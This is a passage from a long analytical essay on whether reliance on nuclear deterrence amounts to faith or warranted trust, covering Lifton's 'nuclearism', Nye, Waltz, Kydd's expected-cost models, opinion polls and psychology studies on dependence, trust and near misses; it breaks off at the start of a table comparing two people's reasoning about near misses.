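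The Harvard Nuclear Study Group was cautious too. Harvard's president, Derek Bok, had asked five professors, including Nye, and a graduate student, Scott Sagan, to analyse the nuclear debate. Their book, *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (Carnesale, Doty and colleagues, 1983), contains the sentence Lifton objected to, which says that living with the weapons is the only hope. TIME's *Cooling Off the Nuclear Debate* also quotes the next sentence, which says that people must "persevere in reducing the likelihood of war" although nobody can remove the possibility. The group relied on the weapons for protection but expected that they might fail, which doesn't fit Lifton's description of nuclearism.

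Supporters of deterrence also compared it with disarmament. Nye points out that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Nine governments with very different politics would also have to give up their weapons together. Some Cold War campaigners said they would rather live under communist rule than have a nuclear war. Nye thinks a country that disarmed alone might suffer both, because it could embolden an aggressor. According to Kirkus Reviews, he also refused to treat survival as the only value, since people who give it absolute priority are likely to gain little besides survival.

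Nye's support for deterrence came with conditions. In *Five conditions for a just nuclear deterrent*, Nye (1986) argued that self-defence is a just but limited cause, which does not justify a crusade against communism. He also wrote that governments should never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, should minimise harm to innocent people, and should reduce both the near-term risk of nuclear war and, over time, their reliance on the weapons. These conditions are hard to satisfy together. A government can't deter anyone unless it might use its weapons, but the easier they are to use, the more likely a disaster becomes. Nye calls this the usability paradox and does not claim to have solved it.

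The long peace after 1945 doesn't prove that nuclear deterrence prevented war. The great powers remembered the Second World War, and both superpowers were fairly content with the postwar settlement, so they might have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact also spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional attack. This spending makes it harder to tell which weapons kept the peace. It is also evidence that governments did not simply have faith in nuclear weapons, because complete confidence in them would have left less reason to spend so much on conventional forces.

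### What can 81 years without nuclear war prove?

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a great-power war that kills 50 million people. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives 500,000 expected deaths a year. Now suppose that nuclear weapons reduce the yearly chance of war to 0.2 per cent, but that a war would kill 500 million. Expected deaths rise to 1,000,000 a year, so the weapons do more harm than good even though they prevent four wars out of five. They break even only if they reduce the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent.

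| Illustrative case | Yearly chance of war | Deaths if war comes | Expected deaths a year | Chance of 81 years without such a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 1% | 50 million | 500,000 | 44% |
| Nuclear weapons, higher risk | 0.2% | 500 million | 1,000,000 | 85% |
| Nuclear weapons, break-even risk | 0.1% | 500 million | 500,000 | 92% |

In this example, the weapons are worth having if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent but not if it is 0.2 per cent. The 81 years of peace from 1945 to 2026 provide little evidence about which figure is right. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 52 to 48. The peace would have to last about 2,300 years before the odds reached ten to one.

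The record is more informative about large risks. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 5 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be less than 2 per cent, so people who thought the danger was that high were probably wrong. The record also gives some support to Waltz's claim that the weapons make great wars rarer. In the example, if the weapons reduce the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, 81 years of peace are about twice as likely as they would be without that effect. But even without it, the chance of 81 years of peace is 44 per cent.

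These calculations treat each year as a separate draw with the same odds. Some advocates of abolition make the same assumption when they argue that nuclear war is bound to come eventually, just as a coin tossed often enough is bound to land heads. Nye replies that human interactions are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. He thinks war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, when the crisis frightened the leaders. If the risk keeps falling fast enough, war may never come. A yearly risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every year never reaches zero, but adds up to only about 2 per cent over the whole future.

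The record can also look worse if the risk varied from year to year. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and one in two, although Nye notes that this did not necessarily mean an unlimited nuclear war. A steady risk of 0.2 per cent a year adds up to about 15 per cent over 81 years. If Kennedy was right, the 1962 crisis alone carried at least twice that risk, and the long peace was due in good part to luck.

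Waltz faces another difficulty in defending his confident version of the argument. Arms Control Wonk called his debate with Sagan, his best-known opponent, a completely unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan just once.

### Kydd on the expected cost of war

In *The Sturdy Child vs. the Sword of Damocles*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2019) applies the same multiplication more generally. He argues that the debate is inconclusive partly because each side considers only half of the calculation. Optimists such as Waltz point out that nuclear weapons make war less likely, while pessimists such as Sagan point out that a nuclear war would be far more destructive. Kydd asks which effect is larger. His title combines Churchill's hope that safety would be the "sturdy child of terror" with Kennedy's warning that everyone lives under a nuclear sword of Damocles.

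In *Article Review 138*, Phillips (2020) reports that Kydd found three points in favour of pessimism and two in favour of optimism. The five points concern the most damage a war could do, how unlikely war can become, people's attitudes to risk, how governments react to one another, and the losses from each war.

Because the chance of war can fall only so far, enlarging an arsenal can cancel its benefit. Suppose, again for illustration, that accidents keep the yearly chance of war at 0.05 per cent however many weapons there are. If a war would kill 500 million people, expected deaths are 250,000 a year, compared with 500,000 without nuclear weapons. If both sides then build enough weapons to kill a billion, expected deaths return to 500,000. This is an argument for a small arsenal, perhaps even one as small as Falk was prepared to keep. Someone who dreads a single enormous disaster more than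 several smaller ones with the same total deaths will reject the weapons even at the break-even point.

Optimists have a better argument when leaders can choose how much risk to run. Kydd models a crisis as a game of chicken, in which each of two countries either escalates or concedes. In a simplified version, the countries compete for a prize worth 2. If both concede, they split it, and if only one escalates, it gets the whole prize. If both escalate, they fight a war and each loses 10. In the equilibrium where neither country can predict the other's choice, each escalates one time in 11, so one crisis in 121 ends in war. If nuclear weapons raise the loss from war to 100, each escalates one time in 101, and only one crisis in 10,201 ends in war. The expected loss from war falls, because war is about 84 times as rare and only ten times as harmful.

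Phillips thinks this model leaves out an important way that wars can start. In the game, war happens only when both governments decide to escalate, whereas in other models of nuclear crises each escalation creates another chance for events to get out of control, so a leader who wants to stop can still end up at war. Phillips also notes that Kydd counts the weapons held by the countries at war, not the number of countries that have them, so his analysis bears less on Waltz's hopes for the spread of the weapons.

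Kydd also studied two centuries of wars and found that costlier wars had a lower expected cost, because the largest wars were so rare. This gives optimists some encouragement, but the Second World War is the only war in his data in which anyone used nuclear weapons. Kydd did not claim to have settled whether the world is better off with them. If the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows, a person could reasonably support or oppose deterrence, so support alone isn't a sign of faith.

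### Did the concept answer its opponents?

Critics of Lifton objected that he explained why people believed in deterrence instead of showing that they were wrong. The First Things review of his book with Markusen called their method "psychological ad hominem", an attack on the person instead of the argument.

Lifton did make direct arguments, for example that shelters wouldn't protect people, and Falk made political ones. Experts' motives also matter when the public has to take their word. A patient who learns that her surgeon earns more by operating has a good reason to get a second opinion, though she still doesn't know whether she needs the operation. Similarly, Lifton's psychology can justify seeking an independent assessment of deterrence, but it can't show whether relying on deterrence is reasonable.

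First Things also complained that Lifton and Markusen treated disagreement as a symptom. They wanted people to develop a "species consciousness", a sense of belonging first of all to one humanity, and wrote that strong antagonism to it "is likely to result from fear". Their example was Ayatollah Khomeini's violent reaction to the novelist Salman Rushdie, which they thought hid his fear that Iran was moving slightly toward such a consciousness. Fear does make people hostile to some ideas, and Lifton and Markusen claimed only that it was the likely cause, but they would still need evidence of the fear other than the disagreement itself, perhaps from interviews held before anyone had raised disarmament.

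The reviewer thought they had also ignored intention. Doctors who served the Nazis took part in the crimes of a horrible regime, while weapons scientists were trying to deter aggression by such a regime. Lifton could reply that good intentions do not prevent accidents, and that people can become numb whatever they intend. That reply fairly defends the psychology, but it doesn't justify calling the scientists' outlook genocidal.

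Patrick Glynn reviewed *Indefensible Weapons* in Commentary in 1983, alongside a collection of essays by the British historian E. P. Thompson. He argued that these anti-nuclear writers mainly criticized the United States and excused the Soviets. He also argued that they had no clear idea of the new order they wanted, because they were suspicious of every political arrangement. Herf (1983), writing in Partisan Review, called the habit of blaming both superpowers equally the "Great Equation". He objected that real political conflicts drove the arms race and that the Soviets had built up their forces in Europe while NATO was doing nothing comparable.

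Americans had good reason to focus on their own government, because they could vote against it and had no such influence in Moscow. Lifton also thought planners in both superpowers shared the attitude he criticised. But the safety of disarmament depends on what the other side would do. If the book underestimated the Soviet threat, as Connery thought, it made American reliance on the weapons look more irrational than it was.

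Their critics also diagnosed people. Glynn attributed the two men's emphasis on American faults to their alienation from American politics. The First Things reviewer suggested that Lifton and Markusen might themselves be numb about abortion. Commentary's *The Cult of Hiroshima* (1985) turned the religious accusation around, describing four hours of anniversary television as "consecrated to Hiroshima". None of these diagnoses, right or wrong, shows whether the missiles prevented a war.

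The hardest objection to answer is that no evidence could prove the theory of nuclearism wrong, because it can explain any reaction a strategist might have and so predicts none of them. Under the theory, a strategist who shows fear needs the bomb to relieve it, one who shows no fear is numb, one who defends deterrence calmly has formed a second self, and one who loses his temper is protecting a delusion.

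Believers in deterrence can protect their theory in the same way. When no attack comes, they can say the weapons prevented it, and when a rival does attack, they can say the threat wasn't credible enough and ask for more weapons. Glynn credited the political approach of Western governments with preventing nuclear use so far, but there are other possible explanations. Herf, who opposed the disarmers, admitted that nobody can know whether deterrence will always work.

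Lifton's concept can withstand this objection only if the people who use it say in advance what evidence would count against it, such as planners losing confidence in the arsenal when they learn of a serious fault.

### What people tell pollsters

Polls show how far the public believes that nuclear weapons bring safety. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,044 American adults on whether the development of nuclear weapons had made the world, and the United States, safer or less safe. YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US will get into a nuclear war* (2025) reports a survey of 1,148 adult citizens that autumn on how they felt about their country having the weapons. YouGov's *The nuclear dilemma* covers a similar question asked in Britain.

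| Poll | Subject of the question | Safer | Less safe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Effect of the weapons' development on the world | 10% | 69% | – |
| Pew, June 2025 | Effect of the weapons' development on the United States | 26% | 47% | – |
| YouGov, autumn 2025 | Effect of nuclear weapons on the world | 9% | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, autumn 2025 | How Americans feel about the American arsenal | 33% | 26% | 33% |
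| YouGov, Britain | How Britons feel about the British arsenal | 29% | 24% | 39% |

The wording of survey questions affects the answers. The development of nuclear weapons includes the development of Soviet and North Korean bombs, so someone can regret it and still be glad that the United States has its own. In the Pew survey, at least 16 per cent of Americans must have thought that the weapons had made their country safer without making the world safer. YouGov found that 56 per cent wanted nuclear states to give up their weapons only if all of them did, 12 per cent wanted them to do so whatever the others did, and 14 per cent wanted them to keep their weapons. The majority view is much like Nye's, and people can hold it without revering the bomb.

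Opinions differ widely by political party. In the Pew survey, 56 per cent of Democrats thought the weapons had made the United States less safe and 17 per cent thought safer, while Republicans split almost evenly, at 37 and 38 per cent. People also care about who controls the weapons. AP-NORC (2026) found in February that 59 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in President Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons.

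More recent polls on policy seem to contradict one another, but a person could consistently want limits on everyone and a bigger American arsenal if there are none. NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits with Russia* reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters just before New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In it, 72 per cent said that removing all limits would make the United States less secure. NTI campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers and helped to commission the survey. A month after that survey, Verasight's *More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it* (2026) found 40 per cent in favour of a larger American arsenal and 32 per cent against, after telling respondents that many experts believe China is rapidly expanding its own.

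A longer series of surveys from the University of Oklahoma shows the same mixture. Peach reports the average answers, given on a seven-point scale, in *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* Respondents leaned towards spending slightly more on keeping existing weapons safe and reliable, and wanted spending on new ones to stay about the same. They also leaned towards supporting a treaty provision that would require the United States to eliminate all its nuclear weapons eventually.

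Opinions like these do not fit a total ideology, one that settles every question for its believers. If most Americans held such an ideology about the bomb, more than one in ten would say that it had made the world safer, and far fewer would support eliminating it. Approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki has also fallen, from 85 per cent of Americans in 1945 to 53 per cent in 1990, according to Gallup. Pew found 35 per cent approval in 2025, though it offered a "not sure" option, which a third of respondents chose.

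Lifton could reply that he was describing dependence, which people may feel without putting it into words, and that the third of Americans who feel neither safer nor less safe are numb. The polls can't rule this out, but they don't support it either, since many of these people may think the benefits and dangers cancel out. Falk's position is stronger, because polls of the public don't measure the views of the few officials who, in his view, made nuclear policy.

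Public doubt may itself affect deterrence. *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Seitz, 2026) reports a survey experiment by Seitz and Lauren Sukin, which found that public opinion changes how people interpret a country's nuclear signals, particularly when the country is a democracy. If rivals also discount threats that a country's own citizens don't support, a government has a reason to encourage confidence in its arsenal, whether or not that confidence is justified.

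### A test that separates faith from trust

Someone who relies on nuclear weapons may have warranted trust, which falls when the evidence worsens, or faith, which does not. An interviewer could find out which in four steps:

1. Ask the person for a claim about the weapons that could turn out to be false, such as "nuclear states do not go to war with each other", and agree on what counts as a war.
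2. Ask which evidence would lower their confidence, and by roughly how much, before discussing any particular event.
3. Find out whether that evidence has appeared.
4. Compare their confidence before and after, in private letters or notes if possible.

The interviewer should ask about confidence rather than votes for new missiles. People can redefine their claims later, so they have to agree first on what counts as evidence, including whether a near miss would show that the safeguards failed or that they worked.

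Waltz does well on the first step, because he made claims that events could contradict. He had also changed his mind before, and E-International Relations explains that he came to believe in the weapons gradually, over thirty years without a major war. But those years supported the belief, and faith shows in how people respond to evidence against what they believe. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* gives his argument that countries with nuclear weapons "do not launch major conventional attacks on other countries". The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in 1979, long before he wrote this, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, after his death. He also gave India and Pakistan as an example of nuclear states that do not fight wars against each other, although they had fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons.

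All-out war between nuclear states still hasn't happened, so Waltz's narrower claim has survived. A defender can say that this was his main concern and that Kargil was too small to count. But his broader claim about conventional attacks was false when he made it, and he was more confident in it than the evidence allowed. The same is true of *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Regional Conflict in the Middle East* (1991), which supported Waltz by claiming that major wars between states had disappeared from every region where nuclear weapons arrived. The war in Ukraine is a major war between states, one of which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

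Nye comes closer to warranted trust. He opposes bringing short-range nuclear weapons back to South Korea because he thinks American troops there are a better deterrent. A person who considered the weapons sacred would be unlikely to accept this substitute. Nye would also like the United States to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He thinks it should have done so in the 1990s, when tensions were lower, and that it must now consider how its allies would react. He is less definite about what would make him give up deterrence altogether, partly because he thinks governments cannot escape the condition of mutual destruction even if they condemn it.

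Sagan, the former graduate student of the Harvard group, argues in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that Nye overlooks four developments since the Cold War, including a great improvement in the accuracy of missiles. He still accepts deterrence for now, but because of these developments he now proposes that the United States stop threatening civilians, never use a nuclear weapon where a conventional one would do, and work in good faith towards eventual disarmament.

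The same test can be applied to opponents of the weapons. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". The decade passed without one, and Nye recalls that many people thought the exaggeration would be justified if war came within a century. In 1984 the campaigner Helen Caldicott said the build-up of weapons would make nuclear war a mathematical certainty. Readers could see that Snow was wrong because he had given a date, but no length of peace can count against the words Nye quotes from Caldicott, since they contain no date.

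## Does depending on a protector change how people judge its risks?

People who rely on nuclear weapons for protection may be less likely to look for bad news about them, or more likely to see a narrow escape as proof of safety. As a result, they may never lower their confidence in the weapons, even if they sincerely intend to do so when bad news arrives. Lifton thought dependence worked roughly like this. Psychologists have since run experiments on dependence, mostly with governments as the protector, that can be used to test his idea one step at a time.

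A voter who knows she can't stop a missile herself may feel dependent on her government and its arsenal. If Lifton was right, this dependence makes her trust them more, trust makes the arsenal seem less dangerous, and she then makes less effort to find out about its accidents. Because she doesn't hear about them, her trust never falls. Any of these steps could fail. She might watch her government more closely because her life depends on it, as a passenger keeps an eye on a driver who has been drinking.

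Even if every step is real, the total effect could be tiny. Suppose people who feel one standard deviation more dependent than average trust their protector 0.3 of a standard deviation more, and each of the two later steps passes on the same fraction. The effect on their search for bad news is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03 of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice in ordinary life. A noticeable effect would require stronger links or a more direct route from dependence to avoiding bad news.

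### Does feeling dependent raise trust?

Shepherd and Kay tested most of this sequence in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012). They started from system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see the institutions they live under as legitimate. Criticising an institution is uncomfortable for people who depend on it, so they may persuade themselves that it deserves their trust.

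Shepherd and Kay indirectly made people feel dependent by making a subject hard to understand. In the first study, 48 students read about two obscure methods of producing energy from fusion, in either plain words or technical jargon. Those who read the jargon understood less and trusted the Canadian energy agencies more to manage the technology (6.31 against 5.39 on a nine-point scale). One might have expected less trust, since a more complicated technology should be harder to manage.

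The five studies had the following results. The effects are in standard deviations, except in the oil study, where they are regression coefficients.

| People | Subject | What Shepherd and Kay compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 Canadian students | Fusion energy | Technical and plain descriptions | More trust after the technical one (0.61) |
| 46 Canadian students | Biofuel | Technical and plain descriptions | More felt dependence (0.68) and more trust (0.61) after the technical one |
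| 163 Americans | A future oil shortage | People who found energy management complex and people who found it simple | More wish to avoid bad news among the first group if the shortage was near (0.41), but no clear difference if it was distant (0.12) |
| 197 Americans | The recession | Technical and plain descriptions of the economy | Among people whom the recession had affected most, more avoidance of negative articles (0.34) and vague ones (0.35) after the technical description |
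| 58 Canadians | The recession | Technical and plain descriptions of the economy | More dependence (0.66), trust (0.75) and avoidance (0.72) after the technical one |

The last study comes closest to testing the whole sequence. After reading about the economy, people ticked which of 18 things, such as growing food or walking dogs, they could do to get through the recession. Those who had read the technical description ticked about five, and the others about seven. Shepherd and Kay took the lower number as a sign of helplessness. Helplessness predicted dependence, dependence predicted trust, and trust predicted a wish to "turn a blind eye" to the economy.

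In the biofuel study, the students learned that politicians, not scientists, had the final say on energy, and those who had read the technical description were more willing to accept this (4.17 against 3.37). This supports Shepherd and Kay's explanation, because respect for expertise would have made them less willing. Respect for expertise could still explain part of the overall pattern, since someone who can't follow a text on fusion may sensibly conclude that experts should handle it, and trust the agencies because they employ experts.

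Earlier experiments changed dependence more directly. When Kay and colleagues made students feel more dependent on their country, the students became more supportive of its funding decisions, and the same happened with their university. In another experiment, people who had read that a system was hard to leave forgave its faults more easily and were harder on its critics. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* names four conditions that lead people to defend a system: a threat to it, dependence on it, being unable to escape it, and low personal control. Cold War citizens met all four, so the comparison with nuclear weapons is reasonable, but none of these studies was about weapons.

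The samples were also small. With about 24 people in each group, only a large difference can be statistically significant, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. In the first two studies, the main differences in trust, dependence and support for the politicians had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, just below the usual cut-off. Real effects of that size in such small groups would usually produce some p-values well above the cut-off and some far below it. The order of events is also uncertain, because Shepherd and Kay changed only how complex a subject seemed. They measured dependence, trust and avoidance, and inferred the sequence from correlations. In the last study, their proposed order fitted the data better than two alternatives, but 58 people are too few to confirm it.

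### Does losing control increase faith in a protector?

People may also turn to a protector because they feel powerless in general, a hypothesis called compensatory control that Kay and four colleagues introduced in *God and the Government* (2008). They argued that people dislike thinking that events are random, and that when people can't control events themselves, they take comfort in thinking that someone else does. In the best-known experiment, people who recalled a pleasant event they had not controlled then expressed more belief in a God who controls the universe than people who recalled one they had controlled. The difference disappeared when the questions described God only as a creator. Kay and his colleagues also reported that low control made people more inclined to defend their political system, and they used survey data from 67 nations to look for the same pattern outside the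 laboratory.

If people need only a sense that someone is in charge, one protector should be able to replace another. *God or country*, a 2010 follow-up, describes belief in God and support for government as "hydraulic", meaning that when one falls, the other should rise. By the same reasoning, people who lost confidence in shelters might have come to trust missiles instead, and later the Strategic Defense Initiative, without becoming less dependent on protection.

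Technology can also play this role. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) reports four studies by Rutjens and two colleagues on belief in progress, which they saw as a secular substitute for a controlling God. People who believe in progress can expect things to be under control eventually, even if they aren't yet. In one study, 155 people imagined that the future was either controllable or uncontrollable, then read an essay criticizing either the idea of progress or the Dutch railways. Those who had imagined an uncontrollable future judged the writer of the progress essay more harshly (4.06 versus 5.01 on a nine-point scale). They were hardly any harsher about the writer of the railway essay (4.61 versus 4.71), so low control had not simply put them in a bad temper.

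Rutjens and his colleagues also gave questionnaires to 25 air passengers during a flight and to 18 students on a campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more in progress (4.13 against 3.41 out of 7), but they did not believe more in religion. But people who fly may differ from people on a campus, and sitting in an aircraft may remind people of what technology can do. Rutjens tried to rule out these explanations by showing that the feeling of low control explained the difference, but the result only just reached significance in a one-sided test. In the last study, 43 people drew lines to show how they expected the world to change. People who had recalled an event beyond their control expected clearly more moral progress by 2020 than the others, whose lines hardly rose. They also expected more technological progress by 2100. Faith that technology will eventually solve a problem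 resembles what Lifton saw in supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, though nobody in these studies had to trust a particular device with their life.

The 2008 finding about God came from about nine people in each group, and a much larger study cast doubt on it. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The team, which included Kay, registered its methods and analyses beforehand. Losing control made no clear difference to belief in a controlling God. On a seven-point scale, the average rose slightly among Americans, from 3.20 to 3.37, and fell slightly among the Dutch, from 2.76 to 2.55. The data were about eleven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one in the United States, and about five times as likely in the Netherlands.

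The failed replication is hard to interpret because the task did not make people feel less in control of their lives. Participants agreed that they had lacked control over the event they recalled, but most of the events were too pleasant to disturb them. One man remembered that a neighbour had quietly paid for dinner. Such a memory gives people little reason to need God's help. The replication therefore shows that this method doesn't work, but not what a real loss of control would do. It also did not measure trust in government, which matters more for nuclear weapons. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2008 studies.

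Other methods have not clearly done better. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018), by Van Elk and Lodder, reports seven experiments in which losing control did not make people see patterns that weren't there. Van Elk and Lodder also re-analysed the field's main summary, *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, which had combined 55 studies and found a correlation of 0.25 between reduced control and a preference for order and structure. They found strong signs that researchers had left unsuccessful studies unpublished. Hoogeveen and colleagues give the corrected correlation as 0.19, which means that losing control would account for between 3 and 4 per cent of the differences between people. A later meta-analysis of belief in conspiracy theories, which also offer an explanation of who is in charge, found no significant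 effect of threatening people's control, according to PsyPost's *Study suggests conspiracy theory beliefs are not used to compensate for perceived lack of control*. However, 78 per cent of the studies had used recall tasks, so the same weakness may be responsible.

There is better evidence that people who generally feel less in control of their lives also believe more in an outside power. Hoogeveen and colleagues found a small but very clear correlation (−0.14) among the Americans, but not among the Dutch. They suggest that the Dutch may look to the government or to science instead. Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that culture helps determine whether people experience low control as a threat. But a correlation does not show whether the feeling or the belief came first. Someone who believes God directs events has a good reason to feel less in charge of her life, and a citizen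 who believes missiles decide whether she lives may feel powerless for the same reason. As with the mortality-salience experiments, the causal claim looked much stronger when studies used small groups.

### Does trust make a danger look smaller?

In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each one, and how far they trusted the authorities responsible for it. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit, but trust made no significant difference when people knew the hazard well. People seem to substitute trust for knowledge they don't have.

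Judging a risk by how much one trusts the people managing it is often sensible. A passenger who can't inspect a jet engine has to rely on the mechanics, and if they are good, trusting them gives her a more accurate estimate of the danger. Trust stopped mattering when people knew a hazard well, but secrecy about nuclear weapons prevents citizens from knowing that hazard well. This finding adds a psychological argument to Falk's complaint about secrecy, though his complaint doesn't depend on it. If a government hides the accident record, public estimates of the risk will depend mainly on how much people like and trust the government.

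The correlation Siegrist and Cvetkovich measured could also arise because people who already think a technology is safe have little reason to distrust its regulators. Trust can also lead people to judge a danger as greater. A voter who trusted the Pentagon's account of the Soviet threat would have judged the Soviet arsenal more dangerous as a result, and the American arsenal less so. Trust moves her estimate towards what her protector tells her, and a nuclear-armed government has reasons to play down its own accidents and emphasize the enemy's missiles.

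A good opinion of a technology can make it look safer. Melissa Finucane and three colleagues demonstrated this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). People tend to judge that highly beneficial technologies carry little risk, although powerful technologies are often both useful and dangerous. Finucane and her colleagues thought that both judgements come from a single feeling, so that someone who likes a technology rates its benefits high and its risks low. The link between the two judgements became stronger when people had less time to think. In another experiment, people read about the benefits or the risks of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, and information about one tended to change their judgements of the other. Those who read that a technology was very useful tended to see it as less risky, though they had read nothing about its safety.

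Judging nuclear weapons to be safer because they seem useful could be a serious mistake. Suppose a historian convinces someone that the bomb prevented a Soviet invasion of West Germany. That is a reason to think the weapons are useful, but it isn't evidence about whether a warhead might explode in a crashed bomber or a radar might show missiles that aren't there. If her good opinion of deterrence lowers her estimate of those risks, she has counted the benefit twice, once as a benefit and once as a reduction in danger. Opponents can make the reverse mistake when evidence of a serious accident convinces them that deterrence never worked.

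Sometimes one fact bears on both benefit and risk. An army that maintains its missiles carefully will probably have a more believable deterrent and fewer accidents, so someone who learns that it is careful can fairly revise both estimates. The error is letting one estimate change the other without such a reason. People can make this error without worshipping or even depending on what they are judging. In the experiment, they made it about food preservatives, which they had no reason to regard as protectors. It is therefore an ordinary weakness that would affect nuclear strategists along with everyone else.

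### Do people look away from bad news?

Lifton thought people avoided the facts about nuclear weapons because the facts were frightening. People may also stop reading about a danger because trust makes it look too small to be worth their time. These complacent people would read an alarming report if someone put it in front of them, while people protecting themselves from fear would put it down.

Shepherd and Kay's study of oil suggests that people avoid information about a danger to protect themselves. In it, 163 Americans read that the United States had either 240 years or only 40 years of recoverable oil left, then rated statements such as that they would rather not know how bad the oil situation was. People who found the subject complex wanted to avoid it more when the shortage was near, though the difference only just reached significance. This is hard to reconcile with the simple sequence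 in which trust lowers perceived risk and low perceived risk makes people incurious, since people should then have avoided the subject most when the shortage was centuries off. Shepherd and Kay never measured how risky people thought the shortage was, so their results may show trust and avoidance going together without any change in perceived risk.

Their study of headlines adds a complication. In early 2011, 197 Americans rated how much they wanted to read articles about the economy, believing that one of their choices might be assigned to them. Among those who had read a plain account of how the economy works, the people most affected by the recession were the keenest to read the articles. Among those who read a technical account instead, the most affected people showed extra interest only in positive headlines, not in negative or vague ones. The technical account made negative headlines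 more attractive to the people least affected. People seem to look away only when an issue is both complex and a threat to them.

Shepherd and Kay concluded that people were protecting their faith in the government. A separate group of 62 people who rated the headlines beforehand expected the negative articles to challenge the government's competence most (4.80 on a nine-point scale). They expected the vague articles to challenge it only a little more than the positive ones (3.46 against 3.03), yet the study's participants avoided the vague articles and not the positive ones. Someone who just didn't want to be depressed would behave the same way.

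Some evidence also supports complacency as an explanation. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014) reports four experiments by Meijers and Rutjens, in which people who learned that science was advancing rapidly then behaved in a less environmentally friendly way. If scientists are about to solve the problem, a person may reasonably feel less need to act. When the protector is a nuclear arsenal, the two explanations would call for different remedies. Complacent citizens need only learn that the danger is larger than they thought, while frightened ones may need something they can do about it. Shepherd and Kay advise educators to explain such problems simply and to emphasise what individuals can change. Chernus proposed his new myth about nuclear weapons for a similar reason.

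### Why a near miss can be reassuring

People who do not avoid bad news still have to interpret it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people interpret near misses, which are events that could have become disasters but did not. They asked people to evaluate the manager of a space mission, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager much more like the successful manager than the failed one. In another experiment, people controlled an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive on through dangerous weather. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that escaping a danger makes the same danger feel smaller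 the next time.

The space shuttle *Columbia* is an example of how this can lead to disaster. On many earlier flights, foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle without destroying it, and managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and all seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return.

On 3 June 1980, displays at the US Strategic Air Command falsely showed missiles approaching from Soviet submarines, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing, and saw that the numbers on the displays were changing in ways that made no sense. They called off the alert. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip, which also caused a second false alarm three days after the first.

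Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alarms for the Senate's armed services committee. They concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machine's mistake. That was fair, and it shows how a false alarm can leave people more confident than before. But their conclusion was about how well people catch faults, not how often faults occur, and a part that cost less than a cup of coffee had sent crews running to nuclear bombers twice in one week.

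The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks the first reading has had too much influence. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argues that scholars and officials have become overconfident about nuclear crises because they credit leaders and safeguards with outcomes that also depended on luck. Luck here means that something other than the safeguards or anyone's control prevented the explosion. If people count those cases as successes, they will overestimate the safeguards.

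Both design and luck shaped the outcome of the June 1980 false alarm. Separate sensors exist so that officers can check one against another, and they would probably have exposed the same fault on another day. But it was luck that the chip failed on a night when no one expected an attack. If it had failed at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the same officers would have had more reason to believe their screens.

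Claims about luck need evidence as much as claims about control. Nobody can rerun the night of 3 June with different officers, and a defender of the system can point out that several more safeguards stood between the displays and a launch. For each near miss, an investigator can at least ask what stopped it, whether anyone had put that safeguard there for the purpose, and how many others remained. A near miss is much more worrying if it ended because one tired man had a hunch than if the first of five independent checks stopped it.

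### Two people, three near misses

The same near misses can make one person more confident that a warning system is safe and another less confident, without either reasoning badly. Anna and Ben both start out 90 per cent sure that a system is safe, or odds of 9 to 1. Anna thinks a near miss is twice as likely in a safe system as in an unsafe one, so each near miss doubles her odds. Ben thinks a near miss is four times as likely in an unsafe system, so each one divides his odds by four.

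| Near misses so far | Anna's odds that the system is safe | Anna's confidence | Ben's odds that the system is safe | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
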